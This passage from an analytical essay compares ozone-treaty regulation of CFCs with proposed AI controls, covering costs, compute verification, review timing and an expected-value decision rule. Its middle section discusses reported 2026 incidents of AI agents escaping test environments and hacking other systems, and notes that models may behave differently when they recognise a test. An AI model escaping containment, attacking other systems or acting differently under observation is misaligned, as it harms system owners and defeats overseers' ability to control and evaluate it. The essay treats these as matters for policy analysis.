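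The benefits at stake are also larger for AI. Scher contrasted a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. This compares sales with share value, so the true ratio is less than 400 to 1. Scher guessed that the AI industry was about one and a half orders of magnitude (some 30 times) larger than the CFC industry. The CFC industry, however, said that nearly $400 billion of investment was at risk.

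The difference is greater for the producers. DuPont made many other products and expected better margins on substitutes, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. For this reason, Solomon doubted that AI companies would come to support controls as the chemical companies did, and thought AI would need more public pressure. Scher replies that a superintelligence nobody can control would destroy its owner too, so no company has an interest in building it. This argument applies only to companies that believe the danger is real.

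### Damage, detection and the pace of review

CFCs stay in the air for decades, but the ozone layer recovers once they are gone. The worst outcomes from AI, human extinction and a lasting loss of control, would be permanent. Some lesser harms are easier to stop than others. A company can stop running a model that misbehaves, but it cannot recall stolen copies or ones it has released for anyone to download. Each year of CFC emissions added a little damage, so a short delay in controlling them did limited harm, but a short delay in controlling AI might do none or might miss the last chance to act.

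The parties to the ozone treaty reported their production, and atmospheric measurements served as a check on those reports. Jehn describes an unexpected rise in emissions of some controlled chemicals in the mid-2010s, which the world had largely brought under control by 2020. AI development leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, but large data centres are hard to hide. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. MIRI's proposal would also cover clusters as small as eight H100s, which cost $200,000 to $300,000, and Scher admits that these are much harder to find.

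Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. One method is to restrict communication between groups of chips, because large training runs need a lot of it and ordinary use needs little. Another is to rerun a sample of the owner's declared work. Scher calls research on these methods early-stage and considers verifying a ban on AI research one of the plan's weak points. In the July version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that new development methods could weaken it. They add that the political will does not exist.

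The ozone treaty's timetable would be far too slow for AI. Its first review was due in 1990, three years after the signing, with later ones at least every four years. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best model would gain

3 × 14 = 42 points

before a first review, and 56 between later ones. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's version of the scale was 22. Lewis's objection applies here too, since a point may not mean the same thing at 170 as at 130. But even if the index is a poor ruler, a panel that had reported in 2023 could not have examined the agents that now worry legislators.

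The treaty's timetable was flexible enough for UNEP to bring the first review forward to 1989. Pachocki's milestones would go further, because when developers could continue would depend on a measured result rather than a date. Someone would have to judge whether they had reached a milestone, but in his article he doesn't name anyone to do it.

### An AI counterpart to the hole

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems are the closest AI counterpart to the Antarctic ozone hole. Nobody predicted these particular incidents or disputes that they happened, but people disagree about what they mean.

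Flawed training may have taught the agents to treat a barrier as one more obstacle in the task. If so, such incidents should become rare once developers repair the training environments. Another possible cause is weak containment, in which case better barriers should be enough to prevent escapes, however the agents were trained. The incidents may also be an early sign of systems that will resist control. Agents would then keep escaping as they became more capable, perhaps in ways that are harder to detect. More than one of these explanations can be true, just as chemistry and winds both contributed to the ozone hole over Antarctica.

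Developers can run experiments, for example by training two versions of a model, one of them in repaired environments, and comparing how they behave. Such a test is weaker than the flights into the ozone hole because a model that recognises a test can behave differently, whereas chlorine reacts the same way whether or not an aircraft is sampling it. A fall in recorded escapes would be good evidence about training and containment but poor evidence that no agent was inclined to escape.

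Some advocates already treat such events as warnings. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, considers how a crisis could lead to global coordination. It recommends that governments draft treaty texts and agree on unacceptable risks beforehand, so that they can move quickly when a crisis comes. It notes that after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, countries could negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency because it already existed. The ozone talks were similar, because governments had adopted the Vienna Convention before they knew of the ozone hole.

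Watson's reason for leaving the ozone hole out of the American case also applies to advocates who base their case on the escapes. If they tell legislators that an agent broke out because it wanted power, and engineers then trace the escape to a badly designed reward, opponents will say that the danger was a software fault. The broader argument about more capable systems would lose credibility, even though it never depended on that incident.

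The analogy also has limits. The ozone hole harmed almost nobody directly, so governments had little to regulate without knowing its cause. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers has already done damage, whatever led it to do so. American negotiators could also set the hole aside because they had projections that other governments broadly accepted, while AI advocates have no forecast that is as widely accepted. They can reasonably cite the escapes to show that containment fails and that developers do not always foresee what their agents will do, but a prediction that agents will seize power needs separate support.

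### The decision rule with AI numbers

For CFCs, early action was worthwhile if p × D was greater than K, where p is the probability that the harm is real, D the extra loss from waiting and K the extra cost of acting now. With AI it helps to split D in two. Let L be the total loss in a catastrophe, and s the share of it that controls imposed now would avert and later ones would not. The condition becomes

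p × s × L > K

The table uses the two median estimates from the forecasting tournament for p. All the other values are invented, including L, which is set at $100,000 billion, about a year of world output.

| Measure | Share of loss averted (s) | Cost (K) | Expected saving if p = 3% | Expected saving if p = 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | 0.5% | $1 billion | $15 billion | $1.9 billion |
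| A temporary limit on new models | 10% | $100 billion | $300 billion | $38 billion |
| A long halt | 50% | $2,000 billion | $1,500 billion | $190 billion |

On these figures, reporting and audits are worthwhile by either estimate, but the long halt is not worthwhile by either. The temporary limit breaks even at a probability of 1 per cent, which lies between the two groups' forecasts. By Moore's figures, a freeze and a 20 per cent cut in CFCs also broke even at about 1 per cent, but officials in 1987 had good reason, based on the projections, to put the chance of harm well above that.

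Disagreement about s may matter more than the dispute over p, which gets the most attention. The AI Futures Project expects capable systems so soon that most of the damage could come before better evidence does, which makes s large. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, so later controls would work nearly as well and s would be close to zero. Two people who agree that p is 3 per cent could still disagree about the temporary limit because of s alone. An overhang could even make s negative, if a limit only stored up progress that a less careful developer then used.

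The size of the loss, L, depends partly on ethics. An official who counts everyone who might be born in future centuries will estimate a loss so large that the long halt passes at any non-negligible probability, while one who counts only people now alive may not reach that result. The EPA's ozone analysis had a mild version of this problem because it counted deaths up to 2165, but the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that a much shorter horizon would probably have led to the same decision.

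K, the cost of a rule, is harder to estimate for AI. The CFC industry knew roughly what it would cost to redesign its refrigerators and foams, but nobody can price the medicines or discoveries that a delay in AI would postpone. K may also include harms caused by the rule itself, such as the extra reinforcement learning that Kaplan fears.

### Too late, or too little known

Advocates of early AI controls can argue that AI calls for faster action than ozone did. With hindsight, governments could have waited six months in 1987 with only modest harm, because the damage built up slowly and later cuts still helped. AI may not allow such a delay. Scher compares developers to someone driving towards a cliff in fog, who does not know where the edge is but knows that every second brings it closer. The first proof that a system can permanently escape human control might be that one has already done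 so. On this view, weak theory is a further reason for caution, since a driver who can't see the edge should brake earlier than one who can.

The AI companies have also conceded more than DuPont, which still maintained at the signing that cuts were unnecessary. Pachocki has called shared safety measures urgent, and Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds its own successors unsupervised. Such statements may serve the companies' interests, but they make it harder to dismiss the danger as something outsiders imagined.

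The reply to the comparison is that governments in 1987 knew what to do. They had a theory that had survived 13 years of testing, a list of chemicals, a score for how much ozone each could destroy, and an estimate of what various cuts would achieve. Some cuts cost almost nothing, because hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper than CFCs. An AI regulator has no comparable guide to which models to stop, and might choose a limit that blocks GPT-4.5 and permits o3. A badly chosen limit might also push development towards riskier methods or less careful developers. Someone who supported the Montreal Protocol can therefore consistently oppose such a limit.

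Both arguments have merit because they concern different quantities. The danger that proof will come too late is a reason to think that s is large for some well-designed control, but ignorance of the mechanism is a reason to doubt that any currently proposed control is the right one. Advocates would strengthen their case most by showing that a specific limit reduces risk, and sceptics by showing that reliable warning would come in time.

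### Lessons about process

A person can reject early limits on AI and still learn from how governments handled ozone. Joint assessment is the easiest practice to borrow. Pachocki's graph and Kaplan's reply made two rivals' loss curves public within two weeks, although the curves still need a common test set. A remaining difficulty, as METR's assessment shows, is that reviewers can see evidence that other experts cannot check. Other experts could check the ozone assessors' chemistry, though those assessors also relied on companies for production figures.

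A review clause needs more care for AI than for ozone. If scientists had cleared CFCs in 1990, the parties could have lifted the freeze, and production would have started growing again from its frozen level. If governments lifted a limit on AI after several years, developers might apply all the methods they had found in the meantime at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict the search for better pretraining methods as well as the largest training runs. That would reduce the overhang of unused methods, but it would also require inspectors to monitor research, which is the part of MIRI's plan that Scher finds hard to verify.

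Restraint in making claims has no downside, and it should extend to claims about the treaty itself. The Center's web page carries a correction that changes Harris's figure for the signatories from 190 to 198. The treaty eventually gained 198 parties, but only 24 signed it in September 1987. An opponent of AI controls could easily find this error and use it to question other claims by the treaty's admirers.
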